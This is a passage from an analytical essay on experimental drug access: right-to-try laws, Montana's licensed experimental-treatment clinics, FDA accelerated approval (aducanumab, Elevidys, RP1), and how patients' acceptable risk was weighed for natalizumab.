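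That is true, but certifiers would need evidence to assess. Companies run expensive trials and give the FDA their confidential results largely because they cannot sell a drug otherwise. A certifier that cannot block sales has much less power to demand trials or data. Insurers and careful doctors might refuse to use uncertified drugs, which would give companies a reason to cooperate. This incentive would be strongest for drugs that insurers pay for and weakest for drugs that desperate people buy with their own money.

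Singer's contrast between regulators' tolerance and patients' willingness also misses the refusals that rest on the FDA's better knowledge of the danger.

### Treatments made for one patient

Since the 2018 act, the campaign has moved on to treatments designed for a single person, for example to correct a mutation that nobody else is known to have. These drugs are hard to fit under the act, which requires a phase 1 trial and a later trial, because there is no group of patients in whom a company could run either one.

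Rossmann reports that by June 2026, 17 states had passed laws for individualized treatments, which supporters call Right to Try 2.0. Oklahoma's governor signed one in May. Bartlesville Radio's *Right to Try, Oklahoma Style* (2026) reports that patients with serious conditions will be able to request these treatments from approved facilities starting November 1. Licensing boards may not discipline doctors merely for recommending them, insurers do not have to pay, and a patient's family does not inherit the debt if the patient dies during treatment.

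In June, Representative Andy Biggs and Senator Johnson introduced a federal version, the Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act. It would cover people who have a life-threatening or severely debilitating disease and no approved options. In February, the FDA had published draft guidance on how developers of individualized therapies could rely on a plausible explanation of the way a treatment works. The bill's supporters also want a statute because the agency can withdraw its guidance and patients cannot enforce it.

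These laws require less evidence than the 2018 act does, but with better reason, because an ordinary trial could not supply the missing evidence. They also pose little danger to future patients. A patient who takes a drug made only for her does not leave a trial short of participants, and usually nobody else is waiting for that drug. But she takes a larger risk, since she may be the first person to receive it.

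The words "severely debilitating" extend the exception to people who may not be close to death. Someone who expects to live 30 years with a severe disability may still feel that she has little to lose. The case for letting her take the risk is therefore similar to the case for letting a dying patient take it, although a formula that counts only years of life would not account for it.

### Montana drops the requirement to be ill

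Montana passed its first right-to-try law in 2015. In 2023 the state removed the requirement that patients be terminally ill, and in 2025 it created a licence for clinics that offer experimental treatments, as GlobeSt (2025) reported. Gizmodo reported in May 2025 that longevity advocates, who hope to slow ageing and extend life, had helped to write the 2025 bill. One of them, Dylan Livingston, argued that people already travel abroad for experimental gene therapies and might as well spend their money at home.

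Montana's rules for clinics that sell experimental drugs took effect on July 25, 2026. A company whose drug has been through early testing, sometimes in as few as ten healthy people, pays $12,500 to apply to a review board. If the board approves, the company can sell the drug through a licensed clinic and set its own price (Hamzelou, 2026, *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*).

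Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) requires patients to evaluate the FDA-approved treatments, receive a recommendation from their treating health care provider, give informed consent, and obtain that provider's written confirmation that they qualify. They do not have to be ill. The older consent section referred to a disease or condition from which the patient suffers, and Montana Code Annotated's *50-12-105. Informed consent required* (2025) adds "desired health outcomes", which could include staying healthy for longer. Children can also qualify if a parent or guardian signs for them.

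| | Compassionate use | Federal right to try | Montana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's condition | Serious or life-threatening disease | Life-threatening disease | No disease required |
| If the patient could join a trial | Not eligible | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Testing completed | May still be in phase 1 | Phase 1 | Phase 1 |
| Approval needed from | Doctor, company, review board, FDA | Doctor, company | Health care provider, company, clinic, review board |
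| Price | Direct costs only | Direct costs only | No limit |
| Reports of serious harm | To the FDA, at once if unexpected | To the FDA, yearly | To the state, within five days |

Montana's law also covers more drugs than the federal act, which requires that the company still be developing the drug. In Montana, a drug that has completed phase 1 can qualify even if no American trial is under way, as long as a medical institution under a recognised or comparable regulator has documented its safety. That definition does not exclude a drug that a company abandoned because it did not work, so it would be up to the review board to block it.

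As under federal law, no company or clinic has to supply a treatment. A clinic must spend 2% of its net profits on free treatment for Montana residents or pay the same amount into a fund that helps people buy health insurance.

### Can consent justify the exception alone?

Every patient eligible under the federal act has a life-threatening disease and consents to the risk, so nobody had to decide which of the two justified the exception. Montana has extended the exception to healthy people. They have no claim to it if the disease was the justification, but if consent was, the other laws have no good reason to exclude them.

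A strong argument for consent comes from the right to refuse treatment. A competent adult may turn down a blood transfusion that would save her life, even if her doctors think she is making a terrible mistake. Because it is her body, they may not overrule her, even if their judgement is better. Jessica Flanigan, a philosopher who sits on Montana's first review board, has long argued that the same authority should cover the drugs people choose to take. If a patient may refuse a treatment knowing she will certainly die without it, it would be odd to forbid her a treatment that carries a small risk of death.

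Refusing treatment differs from buying a drug because it involves no seller. Drug laws mainly restrict companies, which know more about their drugs than customers do and profit from a sale whether or not the drug helps. That is a reason to check what customers know before they buy, and a healthy customer needs to know far more than a dying one.

The dying woman and the healthy man from the threshold calculation need very different amounts of safety evidence. If the drug has a one in ten chance of working, she can accept a risk of death of up to about 47%, and he can accept about 1.2%. If the true risk were exactly at her limit, five people in a row would survive the drug only about 4% of the time, so five survivors would be good evidence that the risk was lower. For the healthy man, similar evidence would take about 240 survivors in a row. She can therefore learn much of what she needs to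 know about sudden death from a trial in ten people, but he can learn almost nothing from it. Right-to-try laws made phase 1 testing the minimum for patients like her, and Montana has kept that minimum for people like him.

Healthy people can consent with a clear head, whereas a dying patient may agree to anything that offers hope. A healthy person can take a month to read the evidence and ask a second doctor, but he also has time to wait for later trials. If the drug works about as well when he starts it at 47 as at 40, he loses little by waiting seven years for more testing. A patient with six months left would lose her only chance if she had to wait that long.

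Longevity researchers argue that waiting for treatments harms healthy people too. Lifespan.io's *Montana’s Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase* says that an overcautious reading of "do no harm" can itself do harm by delaying treatments that would prolong life. The argument is stronger for a man of 80 than for one of 40, and it depends on the treatments working. Doctors may learn within months whether a drug for a fatal cancer shrinks the tumour. A drug to slow ageing might take decades to show any effect on survival, so its first buyers may never learn whether it worked, and later buyers will learn little from their experience.

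### The safeguards that remain

In Montana, a review board must approve each treatment protocol before a clinic can use it. Healthy people there will therefore have an independent review that the federal act does not give dying patients. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) requires each board to have at least five members, including a doctor licensed in Montana, an ethicist and a researcher who understands clinical outcome data. The board must document that the treatment meets recognised safety standards, that its risks are reasonable given its benefits and that the consent procedure is understandable. It must also publish a yearly summary of the treatments it approved, their results and the serious harms.

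How well this protects them will depend on the boards. A clinic may set up its own board or choose one to contract with, so it could avoid a board with a reputation for saying no. The FDA also charges companies fees, but a company cannot take its application to a rival agency. Board members may not have a financial interest in the clinic. If they have an interest in the company that makes the drug, they need only follow professional standards for disclosing and managing such conflicts.

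Inc. Russia reported in July that Infinita, an organisation founded by the longevity investor Niklas Anzinger, had set up the first board. Besides Flanigan, its members include Matt Kaeberlein and Felipe Sierra, who study the biology of ageing. They have the expertise to judge longevity drugs, though a board of people who want the field to succeed may be more lenient than the FDA.

The rules on consent are weaker. Patients must receive a description of the best, worst and most likely outcomes, but in 2025 legislators deleted a sentence requiring it to mention possible new, unexpected or worse symptoms. When the health department drafted its rules, some commenters asked it to make clinics tell patients about the phase 1 results. Others wanted consent forms that someone with a sixth-grade education could read, or limits on advertising. The department refused all three requests. It replied that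 patients are responsible for understanding a form before they sign it, and that advertising was outside the scope of the rules. These protections would have cost the clinics little, and leaving them out is strange if consent is the main justification for selling the drug.

Injured patients may have trouble getting compensation. In 2025, one legislator with a background in cancer research objected that the bill skipped the second and third phases of testing, and worried about doctors' liability. The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025) reports that a House committee then removed new legal protections for providers from the bill. But an older section of the law, Montana Code Annotated's *50-12-110. Immunity from suit* (2023), already protected manufacturers, clinics and doctors who act in good faith and with reasonable care. Clinics must print that section in full in the patient agreement,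 but the department declined to make them explain it in plain language.

Future patients have lost almost all their protection. Montana lets clinics sell to customers who could have joined a trial, and the department refused to make clinics coordinate with companies that are testing the same drug. Sales after phase 1 could draw participants away from later trials and give companies less reason to run them. The Abigail Alliance's proposal carried the same risk for drugs for the dying, and Montana has extended it to drugs that almost anyone might want.

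Montana officials can inspect clinics and enforce the licensing rules, but Montana Code Annotated's *50-12-109. State action prohibited* (2025) forbids them to block a patient's access to an experimental treatment. The FDA may be a bigger obstacle. The law firm Goodwin (2026) says Montana may be testing whether states can take over part of the agency's traditional role. Federal law still generally forbids companies to ship unapproved drugs across state lines, and the 2018 act makes an exception only for patients with life-threatening diseases. A company that supplies a healthy customer in Montana cannot rely on that exception, and it may not want to provoke the agency if it hopes to win FDA approval later.

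Some companies are willing to use Montana's right-to-try law. On September 8, 2026, MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reported the first approval and Anzinger's prediction that the review board would receive at least ten submissions within a year. Hamzelou expected the first clinic to open around the end of 2026.

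## Accelerated approval: lowering the standard of proof for everyone with a disease

Accelerated approval begins with a company that wants to sell a drug, whereas compassionate use, right to try and Montana's clinics all begin with a person who asks for an experimental one. Once the FDA grants approval, doctors can prescribe the drug to any patient with the disease, insurers usually pay for it, and professional guidelines often recommend it. Many patients who take it would never have asked for an experimental treatment.

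These patients can refuse the drug, but they may not realise that taking it is a gamble. A patient who gets a drug through compassionate use signs a form that makes clear it is investigational, while one who gets a drug with accelerated approval may hear only that the FDA approved it. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the labels of such drugs often fail to make the uncertainty clear. Treatment guidelines do not always mention it either, nor do they always note that a company has withdrawn a drug for a particular use.

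### Surrogate endpoints and the trials that check them

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, when AIDS patients were still pressing for faster access to drugs. The company must show that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measure that is "reasonably likely to predict" a real benefit. For cancer drugs, this is often the response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount) or progression-free survival (how long patients live before their cancer grows). A trial that uses a surrogate endpoint can finish much sooner than one that measures survival, which has to continue until enough patients have died and can take years.

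Surrogates can be badly misleading. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the beats, but when researchers compared two of the drugs with a placebo, patients taking them died at more than twice the rate of those taking the placebo. Similarly, a cancer drug can shrink tumours while its side effects shorten patients' lives. Naci and colleagues describe the link between the usual cancer surrogates and survival as weak to moderate.

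For this reason, the FDA requires a confirmatory trial, which tests whether the drug really helps patients. If it does, the agency converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. If it doesn't, the agency can withdraw the approval, but for years withdrawal was slow when a company resisted. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011 and failed its confirmatory trial in 2019. The FDA proposed withdrawing it in 2020, the company objected, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

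In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power to deal with overdue confirmatory trials. The agency can now require a company to have its trial under way before approval, and the company must report on the trial's progress about every six months. An FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) said the changes also let the agency withdraw drugs more quickly.

Starting the confirmatory trial early matters because approval, like compassionate use, can draw participants away from it. But the reform does not require the trial to measure survival, so a company can finish on time and still give the FDA another result based on a surrogate.

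### How often the drugs turn out to work

Most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff identified 129 such approvals from 2013 to 2023, counting each approved use of a drug separately. They then looked more closely at the 46 from 2013 to 2017, all of which had had more than five years to produce results.

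For 20 of the 46 uses, a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. For 19 it did not, and the other seven still had no results after a median of 6.3 years. Yet the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval and withdrawn only ten, so it must have given regular approval to at least nine uses without evidence of either benefit.

The 43% could be too low or too high. Healio's *‘Substantial uncertainty’ about clinical value of most accelerated approval cancer drugs* (2024) points out that the researchers counted only confirmatory trials, so they may have missed benefits that other large studies found. OncLive notes that they relied on published data, which could have made the drugs look better than they are.

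A newer study, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, covers approvals from 1992 to 2022. Of 102 confirmatory trials, 34 found a significant effect on survival. Only 35 of the trials reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

These odds are much better than the roughly one in ten chance for a drug entering phase 2. For the dying woman in the earlier threshold calculation, a 43% chance of success raises the acceptable risk from 47% to 79%. But if she takes "approved" to mean that the drug certainly works, she still thinks her chances are more than twice what they are.

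Later patients often don't know much more than the first ones did. Of the 48 conversions to regular approval that Liu and his colleagues examined, only 19 were based on longer survival. Another 28 were based on surrogates, and one was granted despite a negative trial. In 30 of the 48, the regular approval was for a different use, such as treating the same cancer at an earlier stage, which can leave it unclear whether the drug helps patients in its original use.

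In the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), Cliff says that the FDA gives up significant leverage when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one, because it then has more trouble getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug. Companies also have little financial reason to run such trials because, according to Naci and colleagues, the prices of these drugs do not rise when a trial shows that patients live longer.

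### Aducanumab and the Medicare premium

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials of identical design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When it added data that had come in later, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of about 0.4 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, the drug had not helped.

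In November 2020, the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers whether the successful trial, viewed by itself, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. The following June, the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval anyway, using the removal of amyloid as the surrogate endpoint. It had not asked the committee to consider approval on that basis. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the study of cancer drugs.

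In the drug's trials, 41% of patients on the high dose had brain swelling or bleeding on their scans, compared with 10% on placebo, though most of those affected had no symptoms. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to report the results of a confirmatory trial.

Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year, and millions of Americans had the disease. Most were old enough for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, which had to set its premiums before it knew how many of them would take the drug. For 2022, it raised the standard monthly premium for outpatient care by $21.60, to $170.10. Officials attributed about half of the increase to money set aside in case Medicare had to cover the drug. A pensioner who paid the standard premium therefore paid around $130 that year towards a drug she might never need. Even if she refused the drug, she could avoid this cost only by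 giving up her outpatient insurance.

In April 2022, Medicare decided to cover aducanumab only for patients in approved trials. Hardly anyone took it, and the premium fell to $164.90 in 2023, partly because Medicare had spent less on the drug than it expected. The lower premium gave most people some of their money back, but not those who died in 2022.

Biogen stopped selling the drug in 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, saying its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness. The FDA's choice of surrogate now looks somewhat better than it did in 2021, because another drug that removes amyloid, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 people. Aducanumab may have had a similar small benefit, but Biogen didn't complete the trial that could have established it.

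### Elevidys and parents who choose for their sons

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that destroys muscle, almost always in boys. Patients lack working dystrophin, a protein that keeps muscle cells intact. Most need a wheelchair by their early teens and die in their twenties or thirties. Sarepta Therapeutics developed Elevidys, a gene therapy that uses a virus to make the body produce micro-dystrophin, a version of the protein about a third of the normal size. Patients receive it in a single infusion, which cost $3.2 million at launch, according to *Sarepta sinks as Elevidys misses DMD endpoint in confirmatory trial* (Carey, 2023).

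The surrogate endpoint was the amount of micro-dystrophin that boys produced 12 weeks after the infusion. Its presence showed that the new gene was active, but not that the shortened protein protected their muscles. Penn Medical Ethics and Health Policy (2023) reported that FDA reviewers and several outside advisers doubted that the surrogate was reasonably likely to predict better movement. BioPharma Dive reported that Peter Marks, who led the FDA's centre for biological products, overruled the reviewers in June 2023 and approved Elevidys for boys aged four and five who could walk.

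The confirmatory trial gave Elevidys to half of about 120 boys and a placebo to the other half, then compared their scores on a standard movement test after a year. In October 2023, Sarepta announced that the difference was not statistically significant, but pointed to better results on secondary measures.

Parents campaigned for the drug. In December 2023, while the FDA was reviewing the trial, Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy wrote to Marks about how hard it is to measure changes in Duchenne, and praised the agency for taking patients' perspectives into account (*ELEVIDYS Review Community Letter*, 2023). BioPharma Dive reports that Marks had recently spoken at several patient-group meetings about the FDA's more flexible approach.

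The parents were right about the difficulty. Young boys with Duchenne often gain skills for a while as they grow, so a year may be too short to tell a useful drug from a useless one. That was a reason to run a longer trial, but it was not evidence that the drug worked.

FDA reviewers again opposed a broader approval. In a memo quoted by MedCity News, they concluded that the data did "not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness" in boys of any age who could walk. The randomised trials had not included anyone who could no longer walk. In June 2024, Marks overruled the reviewers a second time. He gave Elevidys regular approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not.

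In March and June 2025, Sarepta announced the deaths of two patients who could not walk, both of acute liver failure after taking Elevidys. A 51-year-old man also died in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. Sarepta had already stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who could not walk when, on July 18, the FDA asked it to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused. Muscular Dystrophy News' *New FDA Elevidys label limits use to DMD patients who can walk* reports that within days the company also paused shipments for patients who could walk, but soon resumed them after safety reviews.

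That November, the FDA put its most prominent warning on the label and removed the approval for patients who cannot walk. It also required Sarepta to follow about 200 patients for at least a year. The study should show how often the drug injures the liver, but it could easily miss rare deaths. If Elevidys killed one patient in 200, there would be a 37% chance that none of the 200 died of it.

A five-year-old boy with Duchenne has far more to lose than someone with six months to live. Suppose he can expect another 22 years, and that a gene therapy has a 40% chance of adding five more. His expected remaining life if he survives the treatment is 24 years, so his threshold for the risk of death is 1 − 22/24, or about 8%. Years of walking matter too, and could justify a higher risk. But he is likely to develop antibodies to the virus that delivers the therapy, which could rule out a better gene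 therapy that uses a similar virus a few years later.

His parents have to make this decision because he is too young. Their willingness to gamble reflects their own appetite for risk, and his might be different as an adult. Parents make serious medical decisions for children all the time, and his parents know him better than the FDA does. That gives them good reason to want a say, but knowing him doesn't help them judge whether Elevidys works.

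Sarepta's evidence is still hard to interpret. BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment* reports company data from January 2026 in which treated boys' ability to get up from the floor declined 73% more slowly than in a comparison group from outside the trial. An outside group was needed because the boys on placebo had received Elevidys after the first year. Sarepta had planned this switch so that every participant would get the treatment, but it left later families without a long-term randomised comparison. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) expects results in early 2027 from another study, which could help it regain approval for patients who cannot walk.

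### RP1: two refusals and then an approval

The complaint about RP1 was that the FDA demanded too much. RP1 is an engineered herpes virus that doctors inject into melanoma tumours and combine with nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack cancer. Its maker, Replimune, wanted to sell it to people whose melanoma had worsened on nivolumab or similar drugs. The FDA refused to approve it in July 2025 and again on April 10, 2026. The second refusal prompted Singer to complain in Reason about regulators deciding how much risk patients may take.

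The application relied on a single trial in which all 140 patients received both RP1 and nivolumab. Without a comparison group, the FDA could not directly measure how much RP1 added. In its reply to the second refusal, Replimune (2026) said that 34% of patients had responded, with responses lasting a median of 24.8 months. It warned that RP1 would not be commercially viable without prompt approval, and announced job cuts.

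Seven weeks later, Replimune (2026) announced that the FDA had agreed to reconsider. On July 30, outside advisers voted 10–3 that the trial's results were clear enough to evaluate and clinically meaningful (Carey, *Replimune’s RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*). The FDA granted accelerated approval on August 6, and RP1 went on sale as Tudriqev.

The new application still relied on the same trial, and the FDA estimated a smaller benefit than the company had. It counted responses in 24% of the 91 patients it evaluated, with a median duration of 14.1 months. The agency said it had also considered the views of doctors and patient advocates who stressed the urgent need for treatments. *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug* (Gardner, 2026) credits doctors, patients and the advisers with persuading the agency.

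Disagreements within the FDA influenced its decisions on both Elevidys and RP1. Marks approved Elevidys against his reviewers' advice. According to Replimune, a senior member of the first RP1 review team said publicly that the team's clinical reviewers had found the evidence adequate but the agency's leaders disagreed. A patient's access to a drug can therefore depend on who runs the FDA, even when her illness and the evidence stay the same.

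The dispute had less to do with patients' appetite for risk than Singer suggests. The FDA doubted that the trial showed how well RP1 worked, and a patient's willingness to accept danger could not resolve that doubt. The most common side effects were fatigue, fever and infections, which are mild compared with advanced melanoma. RP1 also poses a small risk to other people. The FDA warns that patients may accidentally give close contacts a herpes infection.

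The delay may still have harmed patients. Replimune says about 8,500 Americans with advanced melanoma die each year, or roughly 2,700 between the April refusal and the August approval. If all of them had been suitable for RP1 and 24% had responded, about 660 people's tumours would have shrunk. The true number is probably much smaller, and nobody knows how many would have lived longer.

The confirmatory trial should help to answer that. Replimune (2026) plans to enrol about 400 patients and compare survival on RP1 and nivolumab with survival on a treatment their doctors choose. Gardner expects results in late 2027. If RP1 fails, patients will have spent more than a year taking an ineffective drug, but if it succeeds, some patients will have lost months or years of life because of the earlier refusals.

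### Delay also kills

Supporters of accelerated approval argue that critics who count the people harmed by useless drugs overlook those who die waiting for useful ones. *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* estimates how many years of life patients can lose when approval is delayed by a year. Nivolumab adds about 0.27 years to median survival in one form of lung cancer, and about 45,000 North Americans a year could take it for that disease. Approving it a year earlier could therefore have given them a total of about 12,000 more years of life.

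That estimate benefits from hindsight, because nivolumab worked. The FDA does not know which drugs will succeed when it decides, so a fair test has to include the failures.

Naci and colleagues came closest to such a test. They studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020, and estimated how much longer Medicare patients lived because they did not have to wait for regular approval. The results varied widely by disease. The table's average gains and melanoma spending are calculated from the study's other figures.

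| Cancer | Medicare patients treated early | Life-years gained | Average gain per patient | Extra Medicare spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 21,695 | 34,965 | 19 months | $0.9 billion |
| Lung | 30,501 | 22,286 | 9 months | $2.0 billion |
| Multiple myeloma | 19,455 | 8,159 | 5 months | $3.1 billion |
| Breast | 31,245 | 1,648 | 19 days | $7.4 billion |

Across all 90 uses, about 179,000 patients gained 76,000 years of life, an average of five months each. But three approvals produced more than two-thirds of the gain. Nearly half of the uses did not extend patients' lives, and four appear to have shortened them.

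If we count only length of life, early approval still looks good for people with fatal cancers. If a drug has a 43% chance of adding six months, early approval would do more harm than good only if a failed drug shortened each patient's life by more than about four and a half months.

The case is weaker when the cost is included. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. American health economists often treat $100,000 to $150,000 as a reasonable price for a year of healthy life. At $150,000, the same money would have bought 134,000 healthy years, if Medicare could have found other treatments at that price and had been willing to pay for them. Taxpayers and people who pay premiums, many of whom never had cancer, covered most of the cost.

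A study sponsored by the drug industry estimated the gain at 263,000 years of life. It covered the whole country, and Medicare patients account for only a little over half of American cancer diagnoses, so some of the difference is to be expected. But Naci and colleagues point out that the study left out 47% of eligible approvals and counted survival benefits from non-randomised studies.

The study's estimate also has gaps. It leaves out the side effects of drugs that didn't work, and it assumes that the confirmatory trials would have taken just as long if patients could not have bought the drugs. Early sales probably slow the trials, in which case the study overstates the gain from early access. But it may also understate the gain, because it stopped counting at the end of 2022, when some patients were still alive. It also can't include drugs that companies would have abandoned without early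 sales, as Replimune threatened to do with RP1.

To weigh delay against error properly, researchers would need to know how long patients on each drug given accelerated approval lived compared with similar patients who did not take it, and how many patients the failed drugs injured. They would also need to know how much sooner the confirmatory trials would have finished without early sales. The FDA could learn much of this by granting accelerated approval only after a company has finished enrolling patients in a randomised confirmatory trial. Patients outside the trial would get the drug somewhat later, but its availability could no longer make it harder to recruit participants. Participants on the comparison treatment would still have to stay off the new drug until the trial ended, even though everyone else with the disease could get it.

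## Natalizumab and the measurement of acceptable risk

Natalizumab, which Biogen Idec and Elan sold as Tysabri, is a better test of whether regulators respect patients' appetite for risk than Elevidys or RP1, where patients and the FDA disagreed mainly about whether the drug worked. By the time the FDA had to decide natalizumab's future, there was little doubt that it helped people with multiple sclerosis (MS), and it was known to carry a risk of death.

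In MS, the immune system attacks the protective coating of nerves in the brain and spinal cord. The damage can cause blurred vision, numbness, fatigue and paralysis. Most patients are diagnosed between the ages of 20 and 50. Few die of it directly, but some become completely disabled, so a patient can be desperate for treatment and still expect to live for decades.

### A drug that came back

The FDA gave natalizumab accelerated approval in November 2004 based on one year of data. The drug reduced relapses by about 68% compared with placebo, according to *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (Temple, 2014), a talk by a senior FDA official. Natalizumab also slowed the progress of disability.

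In February 2005, the FDA learned that two patients in the trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. The virus that causes it lives harmlessly in most people but can destroy brain tissue when the immune system is weak. Natalizumab keeps certain immune cells from attacking the nervous system, and FDA doctors suspected it also kept out cells that fight infection. The two patients had taken the drug for 28 and 36 months, so a one-year trial would probably have missed the danger. Biogen Idec suspended sales and re-examined everyone in the trials.

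The search turned up a third case, in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. There were now three cases among about 3,000 people, and two of the three patients had died. The companies, the FDA and the patients began to put the risk at one in 1,000. With only three cases, the true risk could plausibly have been from one in 5,000 to one in 340, even if it did not grow with longer treatment.

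The FDA's outside advisers met in March 2006 to consider whether the drug should return to the market. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Takes Another Look at MS Drug* (2006) describes the testimony of Barbara Crooks, 48, who used two canes or a wheelchair and had given up her job. She had received three doses before sales stopped, thought it was the best MS drug she had ever taken, and was willing to take the risk to have it again. Another patient's daughter told the panel that her mother had stopped using her walker after one dose. "We're willing to take that 1-in-1,000 risk," she said, according to the Sun Journal.

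Anita Smith's family asked the panel to consider the other side. Smith had mild MS and could still climb stairs and carry laundry when she joined a trial in 2002, partly because the drug was free. She died after 37 doses. Her family said that nobody had told them the drug could kill her, and that they would have stayed away if they had known. Doctors had not linked natalizumab to PML when she enrolled, so she could not accept or refuse that risk.

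The advisers voted unanimously to bring the drug back and 7–5 to let patients take it as their first treatment, as FDAnews' *PANEL RECOMMENDS RETURNING TYSABRI TO MARKET* reported. The FDA allowed it back in June 2006, but generally only for people whom other MS treatments had not helped or who could not tolerate them, and it barred combinations with other drugs that alter the immune system. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug, and every patient had to enrol in a monitoring programme. An FDA official acknowledged that there would be more deaths (FDAnews, 2006).

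This is the best support so far for the claim that regulators respect patients' risk appetites. Temple lists the patients' "powerful personal testimony" among the reasons for the advisers' vote, and none of these patients was dying of MS. But the FDA also had two-year data confirming the benefit, and the search had found no further cases. The agency in effect refused the drug to newly diagnosed patients, who might have been just as willing as Crooks to take it.

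The risk was small compared with what a disabled patient stood to gain. For someone with 30 years left, a one in 1,000 chance of death shortens life by an average of 11 days. Someone with an ordinary tolerance for risk could accept that loss in exchange for fewer relapses and a better chance of walking. The acceptable-risk threshold cannot account for this benefit, because natalizumab improves the patient's remaining years without adding to them.

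The people who travelled to the hearing were also not a random sample. The National MS Society surveyed more than 800 patients before the hearing. BioWorld reports that they were strongly interested in the drug's return but unsure whether they were ready to take it themselves, and that they wanted more safety information.

They were right to want more. By September 2013, doctors had reported 401 cases of PML. A blood test for antibodies to the virus can now distinguish patients at high risk from those at low risk. *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*, a 2022 review, puts the risk at 0.07 per 1,000 for people without the antibodies and 1.7% over six years for people with them, or 2.7% if they had earlier taken drugs that suppress the immune system. The estimate of one in 1,000 that patients accepted in 2006 was therefore about 14 times too high for some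 of them and, over six years, about 17 to 27 times too low for others. The FDA had warned patients that it did not know whether longer treatment would raise the risk.

### Putting a number on willingness

Testimony can show that some patients would accept a risk, but not how large a risk they would accept or how many others agree. To find out, researchers estimate the maximum acceptable risk, the largest increase in the chance of a specified harm that a person would accept in return for a specified benefit. This measure comes from people's own answers, so it can reflect pain, disability, fear and anything else they care about, whereas the acceptable-risk threshold is calculated from life expectancy.

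People find it hard to name such a number if someone simply asks for it. In a choice experiment, they instead choose between two imaginary treatments, over and over, while the researchers vary the benefits and risks. A question for someone with MS might look like this invented example:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Relapses in the next five years | 4 | 1 |
| Time until the disease gets worse | 3 years | 5 years |
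| Yearly risk of death or severe disability from PML | None | 5 in 1,000 |
| Which would you choose? | ☐ | ☐ |

A respondent who picks B accepts a yearly risk of 0.5% for those benefits. If she switches to A when B's risk rises to 1%, her limit lies between 0.5% and 1%. Researchers usually have too few answers from each person to find her limit precisely, so they combine everyone's answers in a statistical model. The model scores each treatment by adding points for benefits and subtracting them for risks. Researchers assume that respondents split evenly when the scores are equal and choose the higher-scoring treatment more often as the gap widens.

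The maximum acceptable risk is the risk at which the two scores are equal. If the benefits of B add b points and each percentage point of risk subtracts r points, the maximum acceptable risk is b/r percent. Suppose having fewer relapses adds 0.9 points, slower progression adds 1.0, and each percentage point of yearly PML risk subtracts 5. The maximum acceptable risk is then 1.9/5, or 0.38% a year.

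The 651 people with MS who completed a survey would accept a 0.38% yearly risk of death or disability from PML in return for a reduction in relapses from four to one and a delay in progression of five years instead of three. For the same benefits, they would accept a 0.39% yearly risk of death from liver failure or a 0.48% yearly risk of death from leukaemia. The delay in progression influenced their choices more than anything else.

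These answers, compared with the drug's record, support both the FDA's decision to let natalizumab return and its decision to restrict it. Temple's figures show that among patients with the antibodies, about 3 in 1,000 developed PML in the third and fourth years of treatment, or 0.15% a year, which is well below the limit. Among those who had also taken immune-suppressing drugs, the figure was 13 in 1,000, or 0.65% a year, which is well above it. The comparison is rough, because natalizumab's benefits do not exactly match those in the survey and some people recover from PML.

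Each of the three limits assumes that the other risks stay fixed, so adding them together does not show that patients would accept a total risk of 1.25% a year. A patient who already faces the highest PML risk she would accept would not also accept an added risk of leukaemia. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, point out that a real treatment carries all its risks at once, and they calculate which combinations patients would accept.

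People also accept small risks for benefits that have little to do with survival. In *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis*, patients with a chronic bowel disease would accept an extra 1.5% risk of cancer to raise their chance of remission from 20% to 60%. They would accept an extra 0.2% risk just to take a pill instead of having an infusion.

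### Do dying patients want to gamble?

If a low baseline were all that mattered, people with fatal diseases should accept very large risks for a cure. *Risk willingness in multiple system atrophy and Parkinson's disease understanding patient preferences* tested this in 49 people with multiple system atrophy, a brain disease that usually kills within about ten years, and 38 people with Parkinson's disease, which progresses more slowly. The researchers used a standard gamble, in which participants state the largest risk of sudden death they would accept if the only other possible outcome were a cure.

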